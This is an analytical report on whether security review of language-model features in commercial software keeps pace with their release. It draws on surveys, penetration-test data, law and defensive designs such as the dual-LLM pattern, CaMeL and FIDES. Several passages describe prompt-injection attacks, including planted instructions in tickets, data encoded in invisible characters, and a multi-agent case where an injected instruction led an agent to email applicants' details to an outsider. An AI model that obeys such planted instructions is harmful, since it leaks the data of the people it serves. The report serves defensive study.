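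All of these are costs to the organisation that suffered the breach. The total excludes losses to individuals, such as someone who spends a weekend recovering an Instagram account or whose identity a thief uses two years later. The figures also rest on estimates staff gave in interviews, and the researchers leave out very large breaches. Many of Drift's 700 victims lost little more than business contact details, so multiplying the average by 700 to get a total loss of $3.1 billion would be a mistake.

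IBM found that 78 of the 600 organisations (13%) had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97% of those 78 lacked proper access controls for AI. IBM sells such controls, and the 97% figure became popular with other companies that do. But the sample is small, and IBM gives no equivalent figure for organisations that avoided a breach, which may have lacked the controls just as often. The breaches also include those of models that companies built for themselves, so the figures don't show how often an assistant in an older product was at fault.

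Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* for 2025 concentrates on causes. It counts an incident as a breach only when an unauthorised party has definitely obtained data, so Asana's bug would not qualify unless logs showed that an outsider had seen some. Verizon examined 12,195 breaches and found that 30% involved a third party, up from 15% a year earlier. This broad category covers flaws in a supplier's software as well as break-ins at the supplier. The cases come from organisations that choose to share data with Verizon, so they aren't a random sample.

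The doubling supports Opet's worry about suppliers. It doesn't include the thefts through Drift, which happened later. But neither report separates language-model features from everything else, so nobody can use them to calculate what hurried integration has cost.

### What contracts leave with the customer

A vendor's willingness to delay a release seems to depend on its share of the losses, and contracts usually keep that share small. Salesforce's standard agreement, for example, limits most claims to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose a company pays $60,000 a year for its help desk software and loses $900,000 after an assistant leaks its records. Under a similar limit, it could recover at most $60,000 from the vendor, or less than 7% of its loss. The vendor would also lose business and pay for repairs, but it would have to lose a great deal of business to bear even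 the 20% share in the earlier example.

Vendors can also describe the risky step as the customer's choice. Atlassian tells customers that connecting outside AI programs to its products through MCP is "a customer-elected action", and lists precautions to consider. This is fair when a customer chooses an unfamiliar program against advice, but less fair when the vendor supplies and promotes the connection, as Atlassian did with its own MCP server in May 2025.

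Regulators, too, often start with the company that uses the software. DSCI's *Brief on Proposed Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data* says that under Singapore's 2026 proposals, organisations deploying an AI system are primarily responsible for choosing one that can meet the data protection law. They must also get enough information about the safeguards further up the supply chain. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* reports that the final guidelines also set out duties for companies that develop the models. A small business seeking this information is in the position of Anderson's used-car buyer and has little power to make a supplier provide it.

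### Chatbots and breaches in court

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot said customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow this. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found the airline negligent and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

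People often read too much into the ruling. It does not bind other courts, and it concerned wrong advice rather than stolen data. The conversation took place in November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot was probably not built on a large language model. The ruling does offer the sensible principle that a business cannot disown what its website tells customers. It left open whether a business that pays a customer can recover the money from the company that made the chatbot, the question that would affect vendors' release dates.

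People whose data leaks face a different obstacle, which is proving that the leak harmed them. Bloomberg Law's *Bojangles Defeats Employee Class Action Over 2024 Data Breach* (2025) describes a case, unrelated to AI, in which a US federal judge dismissed employees' claims against a restaurant chain because they had not shown that anyone had misused their data or was about to. On that reasoning, customers affected by a bug like Asana's would have almost no claim, while someone who lost an Instagram account would have a much better one. Victims of a data theft could also lose in court if the thief left no evidence of misusing their data.

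European law is more favourable to people whose data has been exposed. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that a well-founded fear of misuse can itself count as damage, for which a person may claim compensation. The person still has to prove the fear and show that the organisation broke data protection law.

### New duties in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, including software. Its reporting duties apply from September 11, 2026, and its main requirements for secure design from December 11, 2027. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the AI Act, a different law, would not change these dates.

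A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must also tell affected users, and send the authorities a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. If such a rule had covered Drift in August 2025, Salesloft would have found it harder to ask customers to reconnect without explaining why.

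The duty has two large gaps for language-model features. It covers cloud services that a product needs to work, such as the servers behind an assistant in a desktop email program, but may not cover a help desk that runs entirely in a web browser. The reporting period also starts only when the manufacturer becomes aware of exploitation. A vendor whose logs cannot show an injection may never have anything to report, so the rule gives it no reason to improve them until the design requirements take effect.

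The EU's new Product Liability Directive looks more powerful. It makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if the victim doesn't prove negligence, and manufacturers cannot use a contract to escape this liability. It explicitly covers software, including software used over the internet, and weak cybersecurity can make a product defective. Each member state passes its own law to implement the directive, which applies to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026.

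However, the directive will barely change the vendor's share of the losses from leaks, including the thefts that researchers keep demonstrating. Only individuals can claim, so a company that lost its customer database could not. Even individuals can claim only for death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for work. If an agent deleted somebody's family photographs, they could have a claim, but they generally could not claim if it sent their medical records to a stranger, because the directive does not treat a loss of privacy by itself as damage.

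### Insurers step back

Insurers could discourage poor review by charging careless vendors more or refusing to cover them. But in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer exclusions for AI. AIG said it had no plans to use them at that point. In January 2026 new standard wording became available in the United States that lets insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies.

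Companies usually insure against data breaches through separate cyber policies, so these exclusions matter less for data theft than they might seem to. A buyer would need to check whether such a policy covers a leak in which an assistant sends out records while following instructions, without anyone breaking into a system.

Insurers' main fear is that many customers will claim at once. They can plan for one large loss, but a prompt injection that works on one copy of a popular assistant may work on thousands. The Drift breach was a small example, with hundreds of victims from a single supplier.

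Withdrawing insurance cover would discourage haste at some vendors more than others. A large vendor without insurance would bear more of its own losses, so it would have more reason to finish reviewing a feature before release. A small one might release the feature anyway and go bankrupt if the feature failed, leaving its customers to bear the losses.

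## Is security review keeping pace with release?

Drift, Copilot and Instagram's support assistant drew attention because they failed, so they cannot be used to estimate how often security review falls short. Showing that review systematically lags behind release would require counting features and comparing them with others.

### What falling behind would look like

Four measures would help to decide the matter:

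1. The share of features that get a security review before release, including approval by someone with the power to say no.
2. The time from launch until someone finds the first serious flaw.
3. The share of serious findings that the company fixes within a set period, such as 90 days.
4. The share of serious flaws that were of a known type, with a known remedy, before the feature's release.

None of these measures means much without a comparison. Suppose the help-desk vendor releases ten language-model features and 40 ordinary ones in a year, and reviews six of the ten (60%) and 36 of the 40 (90%). Something is causing the language-model features to skip review more often. If the vendor had reviewed only 24 of the 40, both shares would be 60%, and it would be careless about everything it releases. The problem would be systematic only if the gap also appeared at many vendors and persisted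 for years.

Language-model features should be compared with other features of the same products, because companies differ widely in how quickly they fix security flaws. The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses penetration tests by the security company Cobalt. The fastest companies fixed half of their high-risk findings within 10 days, while the slowest tenth took 249 days. Comparing a slow company's new assistant with a fast company's old search box would mostly measure the difference between the companies.

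### Checks by the companies that buy software

The most encouraging figure comes from the World Economic Forum, which has no security product to sell. Its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of respondents said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% in 2025. The 64% includes 40% whose organisations review their tools periodically and 24% whose organisations do so only once. About a third have no process.

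This is good evidence that buyers have become more careful. It is weaker evidence about the first measure, because an organisation that assesses only one tool in ten can truthfully say it has a process. The question also concerns the buyer's check rather than the vendor's own review, which happens earlier and out of the buyer's sight.

A British government survey gives a much lower figure than the Forum's 64%. In DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI. Of those, 24% had security practices for its risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. Most British businesses are very small, which probably explains much of the difference. The British figure also includes companies that were only considering AI and had nothing to protect yet.

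As a rough baseline, only 15% of all businesses in the British survey had formally reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers. On these figures, companies don't seem to neglect AI more than anything else they buy, though the comparison is loose because larger companies are more likely both to use AI and to review suppliers. One interviewee's company, a medium-sized wholesale or retail business, bought a new customer database even though the interviewee had pointed out that it didn't support a second proof of identity.

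A new feature is even easier to miss when it is added to a product the company already uses. A company might have approved its help desk software in 2015 and later received the assistant in an update. Snyk's *The End of Human-Speed Security* reports that 27% of security leaders described their organisation's approach as a "rubber-stamp", letting vendors switch on new AI features with minimal internal review. In the same survey, 66% had an approval process for new AI features. A company could fit both descriptions if its approval process involves little actual review.

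Snyk sells tools for checking software, so a gap between policy and practice is good for its business. It also reports that only 29% of organisations had fully built AI-aware security checks into design, coding, testing and deployment. That standard is demanding, and many companies might fail it for ordinary software too.

Lagonsin (2026), in *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report*, reports Cobalt's finding that 86% of organisations deploy vendors' tools without proof of security testing, although 75% rank outside software as a top risk. This supports Anderson's comparison with used cars, since a vendor gains little from a review that most customers never ask to see. The finding covers all software, so it isn't evidence that language-model features are reviewed less carefully.

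### Checks by the companies that build the features

According to TechInformed, only 1.9% of security leaders in one survey said their teams were rarely or never told about new AI models or AI-powered features before they went live. If that figure is representative, companies do not routinely release such features without first telling their security staff.

The Purple Book Community, a network of security leaders, produced the survey with ArmorCode, which sells security software. ArmorCode's *The Purple Book Community Releases New Research* (2026) describes the respondents as senior people at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. They have a reason to say that they catch everything, and they can't count features that nobody told them about. Their other answers suggest that these limits affected the results. About 86% claimed a complete inventory of their organisation's AI, yet 57%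 of that group also said that employees were using AI without approval. The survey's report treats its figures as directional rather than precise.

Security staff may also be told about a feature without reviewing it. Harness's *The AI Security Blind Spot* asked when developers inform security staff about a new application with AI components. Respondents said that 34% of developers do so before starting work, 53% before the application goes live, and 14% only afterwards or once an incident has occurred. The 14% is consistent with the 1.9%, because respondents whose developers usually inform security staff in time would not say that they rarely or never do, even if they were late for one application in seven.

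The 53% may matter more than either. A security team that first hears about an assistant when it is nearly finished can still test it, but will struggle to change what the assistant reads and where its output can go. Those design choices were behind most of the thefts that researchers demonstrated. By Harness's figures, security staff have a say in the design from the start in only about a third of cases. Harness sells software for developers and security teams. It gives no equivalent figures for applications without AI, so the problem of developers telling security staff too late may predate AI assistants by decades.

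Two of the most quoted results from the Purple Book survey concern programs that an AI helped to write, which may not contain a language model, as at Bee Cheng Hiang. About 70% of organisations had confirmed or suspected flaws from AI-written code in their live systems, and 73% said AI coding tools had made it harder for security teams to keep up.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | Does the sponsor sell security products? | Main answer |
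|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 804 people in 92 countries, published January 2026 | No | 64% have a process for assessing AI tools |
| DSIT and Home Office | 2,112 UK businesses, August to December 2025 | No | 24% of those interested in AI have practices for its risks |
| Snyk | 515 security leaders and specialists, December 2025 to January 2026 | Yes | 27% rubber-stamp vendors' AI features |
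| Purple Book Community and ArmorCode | More than 650 security leaders, December 2025 to February 2026 | Yes | 1.9% are rarely or never told before release |
| Harness | 500 security practitioners and managers in four countries, reported by November 2025 | Yes | 14% of developers tell security only after release |
| Cobalt | 450 security professionals, published April 2026 | Yes | 86% deploy vendors' tools without proof of testing |

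### How far to trust the answers

People's answers depend heavily on their jobs. In Cobalt's survey, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing flaws, but only 15% of the people who do the work agreed. The Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* describes a smaller gap in a survey by the SANS Institute, a training company. Half of the leaders said they had a formal programme for AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners. SANS surveyed only 57 leaders, so chance could explain much of that gap, but it could not plausibly explain Cobalt's unless Cobalt surveyed very few executives.

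Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Harness found that 76% of enterprises had experienced a prompt injection incident. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* reports that about 20% had experienced any language-model security incident, while 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer. Even if everyone who was unsure or preferred not to answer had experienced an incident, Cobalt's figure would reach only 57%. Harness surveyed people responsible for securing AI applications, some of whom may have counted failed attempts. Neither percentage reliably estimates how often attacks succeed.

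Researchers can avoid some of these problems by inspecting systems instead of asking about them. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026), based on more than 1,200 live cloud environments, found that 57% of organisations using Amazon Bedrock, a service for building on language models, had not configured its guardrails. Orca sells cloud security, but whether a setting is on does not depend on who checks it. The setting is only one part of a system's design, though. Some of these companies may use another supplier's filter, and a company whose model handles only its own public documents may not need one. A company could also turn on every guardrail and still let its assistant email customer records to people outside the company.

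### What penetration testers find

Penetration tests come closest to the third measure. The Cyentia Institute examined more than 16,500 of Cobalt's tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Testers rated 32% of their findings in AI and language-model applications as high risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Companies had fixed 38% of the high-risk AI findings, up from 21% a year earlier but still the lowest rate for any kind of test.

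The 32% is the share of findings that were serious, so it doesn't show that these applications contain almost three times as many serious flaws. Suppose a tester finds eight serious flaws and 17 minor ones in a help desk's assistant, and eight serious flaws and 59 minor ones in its billing page. Serious flaws make up 32% of the findings for the assistant and 12% for the billing page, though both have eight. Testers have decades of experience with minor flaws in ordinary web pages and may report fewer of these flaws in assistants. The number of serious flaws per test, or per hour of testing, would be a better comparison.

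The 38% repair rate is harder to explain away, but many accounts compare it with the wrong figure, the 86% of high-risk findings that the typical organisation resolves according to the 2026 report. That 86% is an average over organisations, so a small company with few findings counts as much as a large one with hundreds. If nine companies each fix nine of their ten findings and a tenth fixes 40 of its 200, the typical company has fixed 90%, but together they have fixed only 42%. A fairer comparison comes from the previous year's data, in which companies had fixed 69% of serious findings across all tests but only 21% of those in language-model tests (Cobalt, 2025).

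The age of the findings probably explains part of that gap. Companies had few language-model applications to test before 2023, so the flaws found in them are newer on average and have had less time to be fixed. If companies fixed half of their remaining flaws every six months in every product, they would have fixed 98% of three-year-old findings but only 50% of six-month-old ones. The rise from 21% to 38% could also come partly from companies having had more time to fix older findings. Counting only repairs made within 90 days of each finding would remove this distortion.

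In 2025, Cobalt's technology chief, Gunter Ollmann, compared the situation to the rush to cloud computing and said generative AI had exposed a gap between innovation and readiness for its security risks. In 2026, he attributed the low repair rate largely to problems inside the models, which security staff often can't fix themselves. The later explanation fits the view that the flaw lies in the models, which most companies buy from someone else.

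But Ollmann also advised companies to block the models' access to data, which they can do without changing the model. If an injection makes an assistant read other customers' records, the company can remove its access to them. Many findings that look impossible to fix may therefore remain unfixed because companies chose to keep a useful function. Cobalt sells the continuous testing that Ollmann recommends, though that gives him no obvious reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

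These tests also cover only companies that pay for penetration testing, which are probably more careful than average, so the true repair rate could be lower. Some of the tested applications are new chatbots rather than additions to older products. Despite these limits, the figures are the best evidence that repair of language-model features lags behind repair of other software, and that the lag may be shrinking.

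### Early flaws and old mistakes

A few cases have dates for the second measure. Asana took 34 days to find the bug in its server for AI assistants. Attackers were taking over Instagram accounts the month after Meta introduced its support assistant, and Rehberger extracted data from Bard within weeks of Google connecting it to Gmail.

These intervals are short, but we know about all three features because they failed. A fair average would include features that have run for years without a known flaw. Calendar time is also a poor measure of security, because a feature that thousands of people attack on its first day will fail sooner than an equally weak one that nobody notices. Hours of skilled testing or the number of attempted attacks, which Abdelnabi and colleagues recorded in Microsoft's public contest, would be a better measure than days since launch.

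On the fourth measure, most of the attacks on office software and customer-service tools used techniques that were public before the vendor released the feature. This is strong evidence that the reviews fell short in those cases. It does not show that language-model features are worse than others, because old mistakes such as SQL injection have also persisted in ordinary software. A fair test also needs to measure how common known types of flaw are in new features without a language model.

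### Customers and a vendor that waited

Many customers have not accepted assistants as soon as vendors offered them, which suggests that competition leaves some room for caution. CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that 66% of the organisations it surveyed that July had delayed or cancelled a deployment because Copilot might expose confidential files in SharePoint. The figure was 73% among chief executives, vice presidents and their peers, and 60% among managers.

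CoreView sells a product for cleaning up SharePoint permissions, and 86% of its 279 respondents were in the United States. The question also groups a company that waited a month with one that abandoned the project. Even so, where customers pay separately for Copilot, widespread delay reduces Microsoft's sales and gives it a commercial reason to reassure customers.

The customers who delayed, however, were mainly worried about oversharing, which they can reduce by correcting their own permissions. Waiting doesn't help them find out whether Bing will pass an image request to an attacker, so these delays put little pressure on Microsoft to find such flaws before release.

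Some security staff also want a slower pace. In Cobalt's survey, 61% said they would like a "strategic pause", up from 48% a year earlier, while 97% said their organisations were adding AI to their software and services. They wanted the pause to prepare defences against AI-driven threats, which include attackers who use AI, so their answers are only partly a judgement on their own companies' features.

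In 2024, Microsoft delayed Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent pictures of a user's screen so that the user can later search for anything they saw. Microsoft announced it in May for release on June 18. Outside researchers examined early copies and showed that malicious software on the computer could read the stored history. Microsoft promised to leave Recall off by default and protect the history better, then withdrew it from general release days before the launch. Testers received it that November, and owners of suitable PCs got it in April 2025, about ten months late.

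Microsoft delayed Recall while using it to promote a new range of computers, which shows that even a company competing hard in AI will postpone a prominent feature. The delay is less reassuring about security review, because Microsoft had set a launch date with the weakness still in place and changed course after public criticism. Outsiders with early copies could see the danger before customers depended on Recall, whereas a help-desk vendor can usually release an assistant that no one outside the company has tested. Recall is also not quite the kind of feature considered here, since it mainly recognises and indexes what is on the screen.

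### Why counting flaws does not help

A rising number of published flaws in assistants does not by itself show that security review is falling behind release. The number is rising for nearly all software, largely because AI has made flaws easier to find. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) cites a mid-year update from FIRST, an association of security response teams, which found that new CVEs were running more than 46% above its original forecast for 2026.

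Disclosures have also risen for products with no connection to the race to add assistants. In *The First CVE Wave*, Garrity (2026) found that by mid-May they were up 563% for Google's Chrome browser, 181% for VMware and 157% for Mozilla. Published flaws in an office assistant could have tripled over the same period and still grown much more slowly than Chrome's.

Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) shows how quickly researchers began using AI to find flaws. Wordfence pays researchers who report flaws in WordPress and its plugins. In late November 2025, researchers said they had used AI for 16% of the flaws they reported. By April 2026, the share was about 66%. Wordfence pays the same whether or not researchers use AI, so they had no financial reason to exaggerate.

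The totals also depend on how flaws are recorded. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) links a jump in the number of exploited flaws from 2024 onwards to three organisations that began assigning many more CVEs to WordPress plugins. Because the CVE list has gaps and vendors define vulnerabilities differently, two vendors with equally secure assistants could have very different public records.

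Counting only the flaws that attackers use removes some of this noise. Published flaws rose by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while newly exploited flaws rose by 10%, to 495. Garrity found 28 exploited flaws in AI systems. Many of those systems were open-source tools for building models, agents and automated workflows, and few resembled an assistant in an email program. The low number is only mildly reassuring because a prompt injection may leave few traces.

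Researchers also choose which products to examine. According to HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026*, total rewards for valid AI flaws rose by 339% from 2024 to 2025, and 82% of the researchers it surveyed were developing skills in prompt injection. Finding a flaw in Copilot brings publicity as well as money, so several teams attack it every year. When Kaya and colleagues examined 17 much less famous chatbot plugins, eight shared a basic error. An obscure product may have a clean record only because no competent attacker has tried to break it.

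The growth in AI reports has been uneven. HackerOne's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* reported a 210% increase in valid AI findings in a single year. A later report, HackerOne (2026), gave the increase as 222% over two years. If the two figures use the same definitions and starting point, nearly all the growth came in the first year. Reports of exposed hidden instructions grew faster than any other category over the two years, by 557%, but Microsoft does not count such exposure as a vulnerability.

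HackerOne also found that, across the industry, the number of valid reports of all kinds awaiting repair rose by 131% in two years, even though the average time to resolve one fell from 135 days to 62. A flaw in an assistant may therefore wait months for the same reasons as any other flaw, so the long repair times for some Copilot flaws don't by themselves show that Microsoft treats assistants less carefully than its other products.

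### A comparison that would settle it

A researcher could answer the question by pairing each language-model feature with an ordinary feature that the same vendor added to the same product within about six months. The two should have similar access to private data and similar exposure to text from strangers. The help desk's assistant might be paired with a new tool that imports customers' emails and forwards them according to fixed rules. A new colour scheme would be a poor match because it needs little security review.

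The first measure would come from the vendor's internal records, which should show when the security team first heard of each feature, how many hours it spent on the review, what it found, and whether anyone overruled it. For the other measures, the same testers would attack both features for the same number of hours and the same pay, so that fame doesn't affect the results. They would count a flaw as serious if it let someone reach data or take an action without permission, however the vendor defines the term. They would also record whether each flaw was of a known type and whether the vendor fixed it within 90 days.

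The study would need a fair number of pairs. Suppose testers found a serious flaw in 35% of the language-model features and 20% of the ordinary ones. With 50 pairs, the margin of error on that 15-point difference would be about 17 points, so chance could explain it. With 200 pairs spread over many vendors, the margin would fall to about 9 points.

If the language-model features had more flaws than the ordinary ones, the cause would still be uncertain, because such features might have more flaws even after equally good reviews. The records would help identify the cause. If the security team spent 40 hours on the typical ordinary feature and 15 on the typical assistant, and the extra flaws were mostly old ones with known fixes, haste or neglect would be the likely cause. The models themselves would be the likely cause if the hours were equal and the extra flaws came from new ways of misleading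 the model.

To isolate the effect of competition, a researcher could compare assistants that a vendor released soon after a rival's with assistants it released when no rival was close. If competition shortens reviews, the first group should have spent less time with the security team and should contain more flaws of known types. Vendors have little reason to share the records this requires voluntarily. A regulator could require them to, and a customer the size of JPMorganChase could try to make it a condition of buying.

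## Can a vendor add a language model safely, and what does it give up?

Vendors' records could show whether they cut security reviews short, but not whether a longer review would have produced an assistant that was both safe and worth buying. If it would have, a vendor that ships an unsafe assistant has chosen to rush. But if every safe design removes what customers want, the problem is the technology, and more time would have helped little.

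### What a vendor could have known at launch

Vendors that added language models in early 2023 had almost no official guidance, but advice soon appeared. On April 25, 2023, Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models, so that the one with access to tools never reads untrusted text. That August, OWASP released its first list of the ten main risks in language-model applications and ranked prompt injection first. In November, the month Microsoft began selling Copilot to large businesses, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the American cybersecurity agency CISA published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The guidelines recommend that developers model the threats to a system and restrict the actions a model can trigger.

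In April 2024 CISA, the US National Security Agency and several allied agencies added advice for organisations that run AI systems built by somebody else, as most vendors that buy a model do. That July the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described indirect prompt injection in its profile of generative AI risks. The European standards body ETSI published a technical specification on securing AI in April 2025, followed in January 2026 by a full European standard, EN 304 223, which has 13 principles. One of the standard's requirements is that an AI system should receive only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its function.

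OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025 and a new edition of its main list in August 2026. OWASP (2026) says the new edition is based on thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection still ranks first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that relatively few recorded incidents involve it. "Excessive agency", which means that a system can do more than its job requires, now ranks third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. It ranked eighth in 2023 and sixth in the late 2024 edition.

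Some standards for securing agents are still unsettled. OWASP (2026) announced a standard for controlling agents only in September. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an August guide for companies that deploy agents, cites a draft proposal for how agents should prove their identity.

Most of this guidance is familiar work for an ordinary vendor. The vendor should list everything the model reads, give it little access, check its tool calls and output in code, ask a person before serious actions, keep logs and practise switching it off. Vendors therefore have little excuse for not knowing this when they released features from 2024 onwards. But the help-desk vendor can't work out from a general rule about limiting permissions whether its assistant may read other customers' tickets, or how to contain a planted instruction if it does.

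### Designs that expect the model to obey the wrong person

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives more specific answers. It starts from the rule that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. It then describes six designs, which the table applies to the help desk.

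| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model turns a request into one of a few fixed commands and never sees the results | Choose among the permitted commands, if the attacker is the one typing | Summaries and drafts |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading the ticket, and the program allows no others | Change the content of a planned call, such as the text of an email | Steps that depend on what the ticket says |
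| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each ticket and returns only a fixed type of answer, such as yes or no | Make the copy misreport that ticket | Details that don't fit the fixed answer |
| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never reads tickets, and another reads tickets but has no tools | Corrupt the text that the second model produces | Plans that adapt freely to the ticket |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a short program, which then handles the ticket | Corrupt the text that the program handles | Steps the program did not anticipate |
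| Context minimisation | The program deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the initial search | Answers that respond to the user's exact wording |

Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. Suppose a worker asks the assistant to send a summary of a complaint to the billing team. One model reads the complaint and writes the summary, but a second model, which uses the tools, receives only a name for the summary, such as VAR1. The second model requests an email to billing with VAR1 as the body, and an ordinary program inserts the text just before sending. The customer's text therefore never reaches the model that chooses the tools.

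Fixing an assistant's steps in advance protects its choice of actions much better than the content of those actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant replying to an attacker's email. Hidden text in the email could still make the assistant search for extra confidential information and encode it in the reply with characters that don't appear on screen.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in March 2025, adds checks on the data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program. For the billing request, the program might be:

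`ticket = get_ticket(4127)`

`summary = reader("Summarise the complaint", ticket)`

`send_email(billing_team, summary)`

Here `reader` is a second model with no tools. Hidden text in ticket 4127 can corrupt the summary, but it cannot add a fourth line to the program. As the program runs, CaMeL records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it can apply a policy, such as allowing text from a customer's account to go only to people entitled to read that account. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, where a planted instruction can still cause the model to send data out in a plausible message if email is permitted at all.

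CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without data policies, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction. The first two agents handled it as data, but the coordinating agent copied it into its written request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by passing data separately from instructions. A vendor whose agents can recruit one another, as ServiceNow's could, needs to protect these handovers as well as each agent.

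*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the model revise its plan as it works. FIDES labels each piece of data to show whether it is trustworthy and who may read it. Anything the model produces inherits the most restrictive labels of the text in its context, and a program checks those labels before every tool call. If the model has read a stranger's ticket, for example, the program can block it from changing an account.

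FIDES would be useless if every ticket blocked every action, so it keeps untrusted text out of the main model's context. When a task requires a fact from the ticket, a second model without tools reads the ticket, and its output can be limited to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list. If the question is "Does this customer want a refund?", an attacker controls only a single bit, which is too little to carry an instruction, although the answer may still be false.

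Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published on October 31, 2025, is simpler. Within one session, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrustworthy input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate externally. If an agent needs to do all three, a person must approve its actions or the vendor must provide another reliable check. The rule is stricter than Willison's three conditions because it also covers an agent that damages data without sending any out.

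Instagram's support assistant, which Meta introduced less than five months later, had all three properties. The rule was right about the danger, but it gave no protection because, by Meta's account, the check on new email addresses failed.

### How much function the designs cost

Researchers have measured these losses by giving assistants simulated tasks. The figures below come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the designs. The first CaMeL row comes from its designers' evaluation. The FIDES row is a simple average of its results in four settings.

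| Design | Tasks | Completed without protection | Completed with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Office work, travel, banking and messaging | 84% | 77% |
| FIDES, with GPT-4o | The same four settings | 84% | 50% |
| CaMeL | Industrial equipment, with work divided among agents | Varied by model | 21.6 points lower on average; 13.4 points lower for the two strongest models |
| CaMeL | Open-ended shopping, software and everyday tasks, with three commercial models | 52 to 60% | 0% |

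Costa and colleagues describe FIDES's loss as modest, but their headline comparison is with a simpler assistant under the same security checks, which FIDES beat by 8 points. For a vendor deciding whether to add protection at all, the fall from 84% to 50% is more relevant. In return, successful injections fell from 152 to none. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the simpler assistant grew to 16 points. FIDES also came within 6.3 points of an unprotected assistant, but only with its security checks switched off, so that figure understates the loss from adding security.

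Many of the failures were tasks that FIDES is designed to block. Several banking tasks, for example, required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocked this because a stranger could have written the file. Customers may well want an assistant that pays whatever bill arrives, but such an assistant has to act on instructions from strangers.

The bottom row comes from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which has 60 tasks that an agent cannot plan in full beforehand. Each task also includes a useful instruction from a third party, such as a login prompt on a checkout page. CaMeL's design implies its score of zero, because it commits to a program before it reads anything. Li and colleagues count only 6 tasks that need replanning among the 97 in the older test behind the top two rows, so that test overstated how well fixed-plan designs work.

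Some defenses compromise between security and usefulness. DRIFT starts with a plan but can approve departures from it. With the three commercial models, it completed 30 to 37% of Li and colleagues' tasks when nobody attacked, and let through about 1 to 3% of attacks. A model that Meta had specially trained completed 55% of the tasks but let through 9% of attacks.

The loss therefore depends largely on how many requests are predictable. Suppose CaMeL completes 77% of predictable requests and no open-ended ones, while an unprotected assistant completes 84% and 55%. If one request in ten is open-ended, CaMeL completes 69% of all requests, compared with 81% for the unprotected assistant. If half are open-ended, the figures are about 39% and 70%.

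Even the newest models may still need such protection. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' attack tests without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every injection and Claude Fable 5 followed only 1.5%. But the researchers warn that these were not strong attacks adapted to the model, and Nasr and colleagues showed that tests with fixed attacks can be misleading. The models are also getting better at working within the restrictions, so vendors should give up less and less by using them.

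### The help desk, choice by choice

The help-desk vendor's clients want summaries, a search of a customer's history and draft replies. A programmer can foresee the steps for each, so the vendor doesn't need a general assistant.

The vendor can limit the assistant to one customer's records instead of giving it all the worker's permissions. Ordinary code sets the account number when the ticket opens, and the look-up function rejects any other. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a similar limit for a shop's chatbot. This largely removes the first of the three conditions, access to private data, because a hostile ticket could expose only the records of the customer who sent it.

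The limit works only if the program correctly identifies that customer. Anyone can type another person's email address into a public form, so the assistant should not have access to any account until the customer has logged in or a worker has confirmed the match. Workers can no longer ask freely about other customers' problems. The vendor can restore part of this with the map-reduce pattern, in which separate copies of the model sort old tickets into fixed categories and a program counts them. A worker could then learn that 14 customers had reported the same fault since Monday, but not how a colleague had solved it.

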